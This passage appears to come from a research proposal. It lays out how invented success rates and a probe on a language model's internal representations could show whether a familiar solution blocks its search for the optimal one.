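Comparing success rates on the two main versions would help identify a broad but unsuccessful search. If the familiar solution doesn't affect the search, the model should find the optimal solution about equally often in both versions, provided it searches for the same length of time. Under the other hypotheses, it should do worse when the familiar solution also works.

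Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model solves 90 of 100 one-solution problems but finds the optimal solution in only 30 of 100 two-solution problems. In 50 of its 70 failures, the trace contains a sentence announcing a search. The drop from 90 to 30 would show that the familiar solution interferes, but not how. If the probe, with a false-alarm rate of 5%, detected the optimal solution in 40 of those 50 traces, the model would usually have represented that solution without using it. If the probe detected it in only three, and the traces kept trying variations of the familiar method, the result would look much more like that of the chess players, whose attention stayed on the familiar solution.

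The probe might miss the optimal solution because the model represents it differently when the familiar solution is also available. To help rule this out, the researchers could check that, in successful attempts at problems with both solutions, the probe detects the optimal one before the trace mentions it. The probe might also detect information that the model doesn't use. The researchers could test for this by suppressing that information.
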